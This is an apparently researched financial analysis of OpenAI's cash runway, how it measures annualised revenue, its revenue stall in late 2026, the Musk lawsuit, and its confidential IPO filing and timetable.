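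The spending forecasts to 2030 are more useful than the trillion-dollar totals for judging whether OpenAI can cover its costs over the next few years. Like those totals, they are far larger than the cash OpenAI expects to burn. The July presentation put burn from 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion, down from about $305 billion in a May projection. Revenue is supposed to cover much of the difference between spending and burn, reaching $350 billion in 2030.

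Partners also pay for much of the building work, as Stan explains, so spending on computing can rise while OpenAI's burn falls. When Oracle borrows to build a data centre, the construction cost doesn't count towards OpenAI's burn, but the rent does later.

Rolfes wrote in the note that the $60 billion a year due to Oracle exceeded OpenAI's total expected revenue for 2027, which was $53 billion. OpenAI now forecasts $105 billion for that year, so the Oracle payments would equal a little over half of its revenue. But the company's current annualised revenue of $50 billion is still less than one year of Oracle payments.

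### How annualised revenue misleads

Annualised revenue is useful for a company that is growing quickly, because last year's sales may be a poor measure of its present size. It is less reliable when calculated from a shorter period. In early December Friar said that ChatGPT's advertising business had reached an annualised $3 billion after Cyber Monday, one of the biggest US online shopping days of the year. Before the holiday season it had been $2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). 虎嗅网 reported that the higher figure came from scaling up that single day's sales.

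In that case, OpenAI sold about $8.2 million of advertising on Cyber Monday, compared with about $5.5 million on an ordinary day. The extra $2.7 million added $1 billion to the annualised figure. Advertising revenue has still grown fast, from an annualised $100 million or so in March to $2 billion before the holidays. Even at $3 billion, it would be only about 6% of the company's annualised revenue.

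OpenAI's overall figure is also partly a prediction. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, the company adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, based on their recent use. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune. If developers use a new model heavily in its first weeks and then lose interest, a calculation like this would project a year of sales from that brief trial.

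A larger error spread in the autumn. On 29 September Mills reported that annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion. Nine days later the Financial Times put it at almost $50 billion, and technology shares fell. The accounts of what went wrong conflict:

- A source told Reuters that the difference came mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners, and OpenAI does not.
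- Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, cites a source who said that the higher figure included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners.
- The Information blamed one unnamed investor's estimate, made after Friar said that the run rate had grown 70% during the third quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*.

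The investor may have applied the 70% growth to the wrong number. News organisations had reported an annualised $40 billion for mid-August, and 1.7 times that is $68 billion. But mid-August was halfway through the quarter, so part of the growth had already happened. The $40 billion also included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, which is too low for the $70 billion figure to be a measure of the company's own annualised sales. If annualised revenue had grown 70% over the quarter to reach $70 billion, it would have started at about $41 billion and averaged about $55 billion, producing nearly $14 billion in three months. The same 70% growth from about $29 billion to $50 billion would have produced almost exactly $10 billion.

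### Why revenue stopped growing in the autumn

In talks with investors that Bloomberg reported in October, OpenAI forecast annualised revenue of $70 billion at the end of December. At the end of November, it was still about $50 billion. That was about 20% below plan, so the plan must have called for roughly $62 billion by then.

The Wall Street Journal's sources put at least part of the blame on GPT-6.2, the model OpenAI released on 17 November. Early testers criticised it publicly, and one developer wrote that he "genuinely hated" parts of it. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more to do to make the model easy to work with. But the model can't have caused most of the stall, because sales were already flat in October and nearly seven of the roughly nine weeks without growth came before its release.

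Competition fits the timing better. OpenAI had a strong September because GPT-6 Astra, its previous model, matched Anthropic's best model in one set of independent tests at 40% of the cost per task. According to 虎嗅网, that advantage disappeared quickly. Nineteen days after GPT-6 Astra came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which performed about as well as Anthropic's best model on most tasks at 40% of the price. On 13 October, Google released Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price for developers.

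Data from OpenRouter, which sells developers access to many companies' models, support the same conclusion. GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for 5.9% of estimated spending there in the week to 3 December, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same point after its release. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the drop is probably much steeper than any among ChatGPT subscribers or companies with annual contracts. But spending by both individuals and businesses fell short of OpenAI's plans.

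OpenAI itself gave another reason on 30 November, when it disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September to do safety research, and that it had lost ground to competitors as a result.

Asked about the slowdown, OpenAI told Fortune that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that the annualised revenue of its business products had doubled in the third quarter. That quarter came just before growth stopped, so the second point doesn't answer the question. Greg Brockman, the company's president, has since told employees that until OpenAI goes public, its most important measure will be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users, which means staff should prioritise work that brings in money soon.

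Two months of flat revenue hardly affect the forecast for 2026, because an annualised $50 billion is $12.5 billion a quarter, close to the fourth-quarter forecast of almost $13 billion. The greater risk is to the 2027 forecast of $105 billion. To meet it, OpenAI would have to raise annualised revenue from $50 billion to about $160 billion by December 2027, assuming it grew by the same dollar amount each month.

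### How long $130 billion would last

$130 billion would last OpenAI 2.9 years if it burned $45 billion a year, or 3.25 years if it burned $40 billion a year. On this simple calculation, OpenAI has enough money for about three years, until late 2029, without selling more shares.

But OpenAI doesn't expect its burn to stay at that level. If the July projection of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 still holds, subtracting $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027 leaves $193 billion for the last three years, or about $64 billion a year. The $130 billion would then run out in the first half of 2029. This estimate combines a total from July with annual figures from December, and OpenAI may have changed its expectations for the later years between those two projections.

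Revenue matters more than either adjustment. A burn of $40 billion on revenue of $105 billion implies spending of about $145 billion in 2027. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and OpenAI spent as planned, it would burn $75 billion and begin 2028 with $55 billion, which would last less than a year at that rate. The real result would probably be better, because serving fewer customers costs less and OpenAI could postpone some projects. Still, the February forecast of burn was $20 billion too low in a year when revenue beat expectations.

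These sums help explain why OpenAI, which has $130 billion, has tried to raise $20 billion more this autumn. Under the July projection, it would burn $233 billion from 2027 to 2030, about $103 billion more than it has. Waiting until the money is nearly gone would be risky, because investors could then demand a much lower price for its shares, and OpenAI would have to accept their terms or cut spending.

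A large reserve also reassures suppliers and lenders. OpenAI plans to borrow to pay for its growth. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, according to Dina. A cloud company deciding whether to build a data centre for OpenAI wants evidence that OpenAI can pay the rent for years. On 4 December the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record as worries about OpenAI's finances grew, 虎嗅网 reported, citing Reuters. If OpenAI let its reserve shrink, suppliers might ask for more money in advance, which would shrink it further.

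The runway also depends on what the $130 billion includes, which Fortune's source did not explain. It may not all be cash, because a balance sheet also lists assets such as buildings, equipment, shares in other companies and payments made in advance. OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to 杨. Since then SoftBank has paid its last $10 billion, investors have promised about $11 billion in the new round, and OpenAI has probably burned at least $9 billion. If the new investors have paid in full, OpenAI would have needed about $118 billion in cash at the end of September to have $130 billion now, which is possible.

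The source may instead have included assets that OpenAI can't readily spend, or money that investors have promised but not yet paid. OpenAI may also have set aside some of the cash as security for particular contracts. If $20 billion of the total were computing that OpenAI had already paid for, for example, it could reduce future bills but not pay staff or other suppliers. The cash for everything else would then run out about five months sooner at a burn of $45 billion a year.

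## How did OpenAI move from closing the round to filing for an IPO?

OpenAI announced its confidential filing ten weeks after it closed the March round, but it had been preparing for a listing since at least October 2025. Over those months, insiders gave journalists earlier and earlier dates for the listing, but on 8 June 2026 the company said it had not chosen a date.

| Date | Filing | Listing | Source of the information |
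|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | Second half of 2026 at the earliest | 2027, or possibly late 2026 | Unnamed people |
| 29 January 2026 | No date given | October to December 2026 | Unnamed people |
| 20 May 2026 | Within weeks | Autumn, perhaps as early as September | Unnamed people |
| 8 June 2026 | Already submitted | Undecided | OpenAI |

Reuters' *OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025) reported the first of these dates in the week of the restructuring. Friar had told associates that the company was aiming to list in 2027, while some advisers thought it could do so around the end of 2026. OpenAI had discussed raising at least $60 billion, about half of what investors later committed in the March private round. A spokesperson said that an IPO was "not our focus" and that the company could not possibly have set a date. In December, Altman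 said his excitement about running a public company was "0%", Fortune reported.

On 29 January the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was preparing to list in the fourth quarter of 2026 and had begun informal talks with banks. OpenAI had also hired Ajmere Dale as chief accounting officer and Cynthia Gaylor to oversee investor relations, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team*. The hires are better evidence of preparation than the target date, because a company can easily drop a target. OpenAI was still negotiating the private round, and Nolan (2026) expected any IPO to raise money on top of it, in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*.

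### Friar's public remarks and private doubts

On 8 April, a week after the round closed, Friar told CNBC that OpenAI would reserve some of its IPO shares for individual investors. Banks usually sell most of the shares in an IPO to large funds, so individuals often can't buy until trading starts, when the price may already have risen. Friar said that individuals had shown "really strong demand" in the March round. She did not say how many shares OpenAI would reserve or when it would list. She did call it "good hygiene" for a company of OpenAI's size to act like a public one, according to Reuters (2026).

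As an example, she told the Associated Press that month that OpenAI was already measuring its revenue the way a listed company must report it. "I want us to be ready," she said. AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that she also valued the "credentialising moment" of a listing, when outsiders check a company's balance sheet and the SEC supervises it. That would help a company that plans to borrow heavily.

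In private, Friar reportedly doubted that OpenAI would be ready to go public in 2026. The Information reported this on 5 April, three days before the CNBC interview, in Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati's *OpenAI CEO and CFO Diverge on IPO Timing*. According to the main passage, which the technology writer Ed Zitron quotes, Friar had told some colleagues earlier in the year that the company still had too much procedural and organisational work to do. She was also worried about its spending commitments and unsure that revenue would grow fast enough to support them.

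Gardizy and Efrati also reported that Altman had excluded Friar from important financial meetings. According to Fortune (2026), she had reported to Fidji Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, instead of Altman since August 2025. Later, in the same week that the Wall Street Journal revealed the missed revenue targets, its reporters Berber Jin and Corrie Driebusch wrote that Friar had privately suggested delaying the IPO until 2027. *OpenAI’s CFO Reportedly Wants to Delay the IPO from 2026 to 2027* quotes their article.

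These accounts come from unnamed sources, but two newsrooms published them and they fit what Reuters had reported in October. Friar seems to have favoured 2027 all along, while others at the company moved the target to an earlier date. Her public remarks don't contradict this, since she could want OpenAI to be ready to go public and still think it wasn't.

Her opinion also mattered more than most executives' because US law requires a company's finance chief to sign the S-1, and investors can sue its signers if it contains serious misstatements.

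### Musk v. OpenAI

While OpenAI was preparing to go public, Elon Musk was asking a federal court to undo the restructuring that made going public practical. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own gain.

Musk's central claim was breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had used his donations for something other than their agreed purpose. He said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that the donations had no conditions. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

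Musk's complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge let him drop his fraud claims on 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection. That left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep).

Musk changed what he was asking the court for shortly before the trial, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), which gives only OpenAI's side. In January he asked for the nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion. His expert had multiplied the value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the portion of that share the expert attributed to Musk's donations. The nonprofit's entire stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, so an award of that size could have taken most of it.

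On 7 April, a week after the March round closed, Musk said that any money should go to the nonprofit instead. He also asked the court to reverse the October 2025 restructuring, remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and remove both Altman and Brockman as officers. His request would also put future product releases, capital raises and corporate transactions under the court's continuing supervision.

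Reversing the restructuring would have hurt a listing most. OpenAI might have had to bring back the capped claims on profits, which are hard to sell to the public, and work out what it owed investors who had just agreed to buy shares. Under court supervision, the judge could also have delayed or blocked an IPO, because an IPO raises capital. Even without those orders, the company would have struggled to sell shares just after a court had removed its chief executive.

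Musk might not have obtained these orders even if he had won. OpenAI argued that the judge had already barred him from suing on the nonprofit's behalf, and that under California law only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general could seek a director's removal. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had approved the restructuring, and the judge had refused to block a preliminary version of it. She might also have hesitated to undo the restructuring because investors had since relied on it in committing tens of billions of dollars.

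The case ended on 18 May without a decision on whether Musk's accusations were true. After a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). On the verdict form, they answered only questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims. She said she had been prepared to do so "on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). Musk could not obtain any of the orders he wanted while the dismissal stood, so the grounds for it made little difference to a listing.

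Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Swift (2026) reported that his lawyers were already preparing an appeal on the day of the verdict. It is unclear whether they have filed it. Some of Musk's claims were still undecided, and a losing party in a federal case usually can't appeal until the judge has dealt with every claim, unless she allows an earlier appeal.

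Those claims allege that OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft breaks competition law. Gonzalez Rogers put the antitrust part of the case on hold when she scheduled the trial, according to Law360's *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*. In July Musk won an order that could lead her to consider the claims, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*. She has sounded sceptical, saying after the trial that there was "a lot of competition" in the industry.

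An appeal would also be difficult to win. The date by which Musk should have realised he had a claim is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported this finding. An appeal would not automatically stop OpenAI from selling shares, though the company would have to describe any important pending litigation in its S-1.

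### The reports of 20 May and the announcement of 8 June

Two days after the verdict, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was about to file. Echo Wang of Reuters wrote that the company was working on a draft prospectus with the investment banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and hoped to list as early as September. (The prospectus is the main part of an S-1, and investors read it before deciding whether to buy.) Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) cited a source who expected a confidential filing "as soon as Friday", 22 May, and a listing in the autumn, but said the timing was uncertain.

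Lawyers, bankers and auditors usually need at least several weeks to prepare a first draft of an IPO filing. If on 20 May OpenAI was days or weeks from filing, they had almost certainly begun before the jury's verdict removed an obstacle to going public.

Anthropic disclosed on 1 June that it was moving towards an IPO. A week later OpenAI published *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), which said the company had "recently submitted a confidential S-1" and was announcing this because it expected the news to leak. OpenAI had not decided when to list and warned that a listing might take a while. It thought some things would be easier to do as a private company but did not name them. The filing gave it "the option to go public sooner if that ends up being best".

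The statement is only a few sentences long, partly because of SEC Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned share sale without the announcement counting as an offer to sell, as long as it gives only basic facts. The company may not name its banks, for example. OpenAI chose to lower the expectations raised by the reports of 20 May by warning that a listing might take a while, which the rule did not require. The warning made clear that a September listing was not certain.

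OpenAI most likely filed between 20 May and 8 June. It has confirmed only that it had filed by 8 June, and if the reports of 20 May were right, it had not yet filed then. Many websites give the date as 22 May, probably because they treated Bloomberg's "as soon as Friday" as a confirmed date. If OpenAI goes ahead with a listing, it will have to publish its earlier drafts, and the SEC's public database will show when it submitted each one.

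### From a draft S-1 to the first trade

Congress first allowed confidential filing in 2012, for companies with annual revenue below $1 billion. In 2017 the SEC's staff extended it to companies of any size, so OpenAI could use it despite revenue of about $2 billion a month.

For a company as large as OpenAI, the draft S-1 normally includes three years of audited income figures. SEC staff check whether the document is complete and clear, not whether the shares are a good investment. They usually send their first comments after about four weeks, and might ask, for example, how OpenAI calculates its annualised revenue. The company replies and submits a revised draft, and the process repeats until the staff have no more questions. Two or three rounds of comments are common, though an unusual company may need more.

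During the review, the company may hold private meetings with large investors to find out whether they are interested and what they might pay. SEC Rule 163B has allowed this for companies of every size since 2019. Investors can't place binding orders at these meetings. If they are unenthusiastic, the company can change its plans before the public sees its accounts.

The company must then publish the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, the presentations where executives and bankers try to sell the shares. Wang expected SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, to file on 20 May, for example. If it did publish that day, its roadshow could start on 4 June at the earliest, and it had begun by 8 June.

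Publishing the filing also lets competitors read the company's accounts and list of risks. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook told Axios (*OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*, 2026) that if Anthropic published first, OpenAI could study its disclosures and adjust its own. A company still in confidential review can do this without revealing its own accounts or risks to competitors.

Before the roadshow, the company usually announces a price range, and the banks then collect orders. Suppose Ana's bakeries offer 20 shares for $1 million to $1.2 million each. Investors would buy 50 shares if the price were $1 million, 20 at $1.1 million and 12 at $1.2 million. Ana can sell all 20 for at most $1.1 million each, though her bankers may advise a lower price so that buyers are more likely to make a profit. Once the SEC declares the S-1 effective, the company and its banks set the price, usually after the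 stock market closes. The shares normally start trading the next day, and the company receives its money shortly afterwards.

The timetable below shows how this could have led to a September listing, counting from either the rumoured filing date or the latest possible one. It allows four weeks for the first comments, four for each of two further rounds, and two for the roadshow.

| Step | Filing on 22 May | Filing on 8 June |
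|---|---|---|
| First SEC comments | 19 June | 6 July |
| Second comments | 17 July | 3 August |
| Review ends and OpenAI publishes the S-1 | 14 August | 31 August |
| Earliest start of the roadshow | 29 August | 15 September |
| Pricing | About 12 September | 29 September |
| First trade | Mid-September | 30 September |

A September listing was therefore feasible with either filing date, but the later date left no room for delay. With either date, one more four-week round of SEC comments would have pushed the listing into October. A company can save time by publishing its S-1 while SEC staff still have minor questions, but OpenAI's nonprofit control and its deals with suppliers that are also shareholders gave the SEC more to ask about than usual.

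OpenAI would also have needed newer accounts for a September listing. For an IPO, the latest figures in an S-1 generally have to be less than 135 days old when the SEC declares the filing effective, so figures to 31 March would have been usable only until 12 August. Friar's staff would have had to prepare accounts up to 30 June while answering the SEC's questions, which is the kind of procedural work she was reportedly worried about.

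OpenAI had no obligation to complete this process. A company pays no SEC registration fee for a confidential draft and can stop work on it at any time. Even after publishing an S-1, the company can ask to withdraw the filing. The banks normally commit to buying the shares only when they and the company agree on the price, the night before trading begins. OpenAI's confidential filing also did not trigger Amazon's $35 billion payment.

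To keep the option open, OpenAI has to pay lawyers and auditors to update the draft as its figures go out of date and its business changes, and the SEC's staff may have new questions about the changes. The fees are trivial for a company burning billions of dollars a quarter. The work also takes up more of the finance department's time, but much of it would be necessary for a listing in 2027 too.

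## What reasons did commentators give in May 2026 for listing so soon?

OpenAI had not announced a listing when commentators began giving reasons for one. In May 2026 and the months before, they gave five. Share prices were high and might fall. OpenAI needed more money than private investors could keep supplying. SpaceX and Anthropic were about to approach the same buyers. Staff and early investors wanted to sell. An IPO would also release Amazon's conditional $35 billion.

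Altman's public remarks directly support only the need for money as a reason. Fortune reported that he cited this need in autumn 2025 as a reason why an IPO was the likely path. It also quoted him as saying in December, "We need lots of capital," and that OpenAI would be "very late to go public" compared with earlier companies. In the week of 20 May, he reportedly told staff that filing for an IPO was different from being ready for one and that OpenAI would not list until it was ready, which suggests he was in no hurry. The Information first reported those remarks, and Nolan (2026) repeated them in *The big questions looming over OpenAI’s trillion-dollar IPO*.

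### High prices that might not last

Siegler wrote in *Inklings #013*, the 22 May issue of his technology newsletter, that a market collapse could "slam the IPO window shut for a long time" and limit OpenAI's access to capital. An IPO window is a period when investors readily buy shares in newly listed companies. Siegler thought a confidential filing would let OpenAI move quickly if the window seemed about to close.

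Stock prices were high. *Will SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic Mega IPOs Break The Bull Market?* (Suresh, 2026) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average closed at a record on 21 May, and that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite had also set records that month. Miami Herald's *BofA raises red flag on SpaceX, OpenAI IPOs* (2026), citing Bloomberg and TipRanks, reports that Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America, told clients that conditions looked "so bubbly". He warned that the new listings could push technology's share of the stock market above 48%, the level at which he said earlier bubbles had peaked.

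The listings alone would probably not have taken technology past 48% of the S&P 500. Technology already made up a little over 44% of the index, which was worth about $60 trillion, according to Yardeni Research figures reported by Sri (2026) on 2 June. To reach 48%, the three newcomers would have needed a combined value of about $4.6 trillion, but forecasts ranged from $3 trillion to $4 trillion. Hartnett was also warning investors, not advising OpenAI, though the market conditions he warned about often favor sellers.

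The hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the IPOs of 1999 and 2000 caused the bear market of 2001 and 2002, because insiders sold heavily once their lock-ups ended, TheStreet Pro reported. If he was right, a company that listed late in a wave of IPOs would have to sell its shares while insiders at the earlier companies were selling theirs. SpaceX planned to list in June, so a typical six-month lock-up there would have ended in December.

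If a company lists because its shares are overpriced, the existing owners gain at the buyers' expense. Suppose the 80 shares in Ana's company are really worth $1 million each, but the public will pay $1.5 million. She sells 20 new shares for $30 million. The company is then worth $110 million, or $1.1 million a share, so the buyers have lost $8 million and the existing owners have gained $8 million. An investor who believed OpenAI was listing for this reason should have offered less for its shares.

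Siegler's version of the argument does not require the shares to be overpriced, because a company can think its price is fair and still want to sell before a crash scares investors away. That is a better reason for buyers, though they would still own the shares during the crash.

### Could private investors keep paying?

In February, Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) argued that the AI race had become so expensive that even its strongest companies were "being pushed toward public markets". On 20 May, Fudan University's *The IPO Race Among Three AI Giants* (2026) called going public "an inevitable path" and described a shift from venture capital to public money. Fortune (2026) had reported in January on a projection by the bank HSBC that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the money it needed by 2030, even with revenue of as much as $213 billion. On 9 June, Nate Elliott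 of the research firm Emarketer said that OpenAI had few other places to look for capital on this scale.

OpenAI did not seem to need an IPO to raise money. It had just raised $122 billion privately, while press reports suggested that it would seek about $60 billion in an IPO. The Irish Times' *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) pointed out on 31 May that young companies once had to list to pay for their growth, but can now fund years of it privately. The investment adviser Cambridge Associates concluded that these IPOs were also meant to let shareholders sell, establish a public price and find a wider group of owners.

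Still, OpenAI could not assume that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank would commit as much again, so the case for listing at some point was strong. The case for listing in September 2026 was much weaker. In February, OpenAI forecast that it would burn $25 billion in cash in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, or $82 billion in total. Investors had promised $87 billion in March, not counting Amazon's conditional money. The forecast burn for 2028 was another $85 billion, according to Outlook Business, so on the figures available in May, OpenAI needed a large new source of money by about the end of 2027. A prudent company would raise it some months before then, but not necessarily more than a year before.

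### Getting to market before Anthropic

On 20 May, news of OpenAI's planned filing, SpaceX's public S-1 and leaked figures showing that Anthropic was close to a profit appeared within hours of each other. The next day, in *The Great AI IPO Race*, Siegler doubted that this was a coincidence and wrote that it felt "like jockeying". In his newsletter of 22 May, he argued that OpenAI had to file to keep its lead over Anthropic. He thought that if Anthropic, with its better growth and margins, listed first, OpenAI's IPO could be "in a lot of trouble".

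He worried that the first AI developer to list would influence what investors paid for the next, because investors often value a company by looking at the price of a similar one. Rolfes had made the same argument on 28 April, warning that Anthropic or the data software company Databricks could set a standard that OpenAI would have to meet.

Anthropic's private round of 28 May shows how much this could matter. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), a note dated 2 June, reported that the round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, or 20.5 times its annualised revenue of $47 billion, and estimated OpenAI's annualised revenue at $25 billion to $33 billion. At Anthropic's multiple, OpenAI would have been worth between $513 billion and $677 billion, well below the $852 billion that investors accepted in March. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because only Anthropic counts sales through cloud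 partners. Counting both companies' revenue in the same way would raise Anthropic's multiple and therefore OpenAI's implied value.

Listing first would have protected OpenAI from this comparison only if investors did not already know how Anthropic was doing, and they had learned a good deal from the leaks. Anthropic's audited accounts would also have come out soon after OpenAI's IPO. If they made OpenAI look expensive, its share price would have fallen, and its new shareholders would have taken the loss while OpenAI kept the money it had raised at the higher price.

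### Was there enough money for three giant offerings?

Another reason to list early was that investors' money might run out. Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm, told Reuters in April that an offering as large as SpaceX's could "suck up the oxygen in the market", as he said Facebook's had in 2012. Television commentator Jim Cramer said on CNBC in mid-May, "Too much supply and the market breaks down." Both were worried about the market as a whole, but a company that accepted their argument would not want to be the third to list.

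In a post first published in February, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz assumed that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would each sell between 15% and 20% of their shares, as large technology companies had usually done, and that all three would do so in a single quarter. Together they would then have to raise between $432 billion and $576 billion. All US IPOs from 2016 to 2025 had raised $469 billion in total.

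The companies had no such plans. According to reports in May, SpaceX would raise about $75 billion, OpenAI $60 billion and Anthropic a little over $60 billion, or about $195 billion in total. Rolfes's range in June was also lower than Tunguz's, because Rolfes assumed each company would sell only 5% to 10% of its shares. The last column below compares each total with Yardeni's figure of $75.6 trillion for the whole US stock market.

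| Assumption | Raised by all three | Percentage of the US market |
|---|---|---|
| Each sells 15% to 20% of its shares | $432 billion to $576 billion | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| Each sells 5% to 10% | $180 billion to $365 billion | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Amounts in press reports | About $195 billion | 0.3% |

Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 mortgage crisis, dismissed the worry about the supply of shares. He told subscribers in an online chat that companies put out "just a small little bit" of stock to get a sharp rise on the first day, so the effect on the market is minimal. On 2 June Yardeni went further and suggested that investors might face a shortage of shares, since SpaceX planned to sell only about 4.3% of its stock.

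Burry and Yardeni were probably right that the US market could absorb $195 billion. But the $75.6 trillion is the value of shares people already own, not cash available to buy new ones. Rolfes expected pension funds and other large investors to pay for the new shares by selling Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Those sales could lower the prices of the companies investors were most likely to compare with OpenAI, even if the overall market hardly moved.

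There was also little precedent for offerings this large. Early in the year, PitchBook (2026) assumed that the three would raise only $100 billion to $125 billion in total, and estimated that even this would roughly match what all IPOs of venture-backed US companies had raised in the previous decade. Gandel, in *Market IPO launchpad can accomodate 5 SpaceXes*, put the record for a single year at $119 billion, set in 2021. Rolfes put the 2021 total at $155 billion, but the reported plans exceeded that too.

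By 17 June, when Gandel wrote, SpaceX had sold its $75 billion of shares and their price had risen. That was good evidence investors would buy one enormous offering, but it couldn't show they would buy two more soon afterwards.

Selling only a small part of the company also weakens the argument that OpenAI had to list because it needed so much capital. A $60 billion IPO would have covered the cash OpenAI then expected to burn in 2027, with $3 billion left over. The company would have had to sell more shares later, and its ability to do so would have depended partly on how investors in the IPO had fared.

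### Staff, early investors and Amazon

Fortune suggested in January that competition for staff might be pushing OpenAI towards an early IPO. Few employees would want to leave just before they could sell their shares, and the prospect of a listing could help attract new staff. The effect on retention may not last long, though, because employees can sell their shares and leave once trading has begun and any lock-up has ended.

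Venture capital funds also wanted cash, because they have to return money to their own backers. Fortune (2026) wrote on 20 March that they had been "starved for liquidity for half a decade". Some shareholders might therefore have pressed for a listing, but more than half of OpenAI belonged to Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation after the restructuring, and neither is a venture fund with a deadline for repaying investors.

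Some individuals had a great deal to gain from a listing. Brockman testified that his holdings were worth nearly $30 billion, and Nolan calculated that they could be worth about $35 billion if OpenAI listed at $1 trillion. But employees did not need an IPO to sell their shares, because OpenAI had already arranged sales for them. On 8 June, Quartz (2026) cited a CNBC report that the company was preparing another.

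The Information had reported in February that a listing might release Amazon's $35 billion, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). With another $60 billion from public investors, a listing could have brought in $95 billion. But Amazon's commitment ran until the end of 2028, so OpenAI could have listed in 2027 and still received the $35 billion.

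OpenAI's need for capital, its staff's wish to sell shares and Amazon's condition are compatible reasons for listing, but none of them required a listing in 2026. High prices and the race with Anthropic favoured listing quickly, but largely because investors might later learn something that would make them pay less. Selling early for that reason conflicts with the need for capital, because a company that expects to sell shares repeatedly has good reason not to overcharge its first buyers.

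### The case for waiting

Rolfes argued in his April note, *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait*, that OpenAI would have to wait, despite the title. He moved his estimate of a realistic listing date from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the middle or end of 2027. After the missed revenue targets, he wrote, investors would want "several more quarters of clean execution" before they could judge how $1.15 trillion of supplier contracts would turn into free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and equipment purchases. He thought waiting would hurt OpenAI because Anthropic might list first, but he didn't think listing before it was ready would solve that problem.

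PitchBook scores AI companies out of 10 on what it calls business quality. In March it gave OpenAI 4.2, with 3 for governance and 4 for capital efficiency. Rolfes expected the total to fall below 4, partly because of the reported disagreement between Altman and Friar over spending. The score rose to 4.8 in his June note.

| Dimension | Weight | June score | One of the reasons Rolfes gave |
|---|---|---|---|
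| Capital efficiency | 20% | 4 | Annualised revenue of only $0.16 for each dollar raised |
| Revenue quality | 25% | 5 | 41% of subscribers leave within a year |
| Compute independence | 15% | 5 | About $1.2 trillion of commitments to suppliers |
| Governance | 20% | 4 | The size of the Foundation's warrant is unknown |
| Durability of its advantages | 20% | 6 | 905 million weekly users, but a falling share of AI web traffic |

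The higher score is a reason to be cautious about the April forecast. The governance score rose from 3 to 4, although every point Rolfes listed under it in June was a criticism. The capital efficiency score did not change. If PitchBook kept the same weights, most of the improvement must have come from the other three dimensions, including revenue quality, which he had described in April as under pressure.

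Rolfes also divided each company's valuation by its score. OpenAI was valued at $177.5 billion a point and Databricks at $15.1 billion, which he took as a sign that OpenAI's price had nothing to do with its quality. This is a poor measure because it makes large companies look expensive simply for being large. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no revenue and the lowest score of the five, came out cheapest at $13.9 billion a point.

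His estimate of what OpenAI would have to earn is more persuasive. He assumed that investors want a return of 10% a year and that free cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030. To be worth $852 billion now, OpenAI would then need free cash flow of about $95 billion to $105 billion in 2030. If free cash flow were 25% of revenue, it would need revenue of at least $380 billion that year, and at 15% it might need as much as $700 billion. OpenAI projected at the time that its 2030 revenue would be a little over $280 billion.

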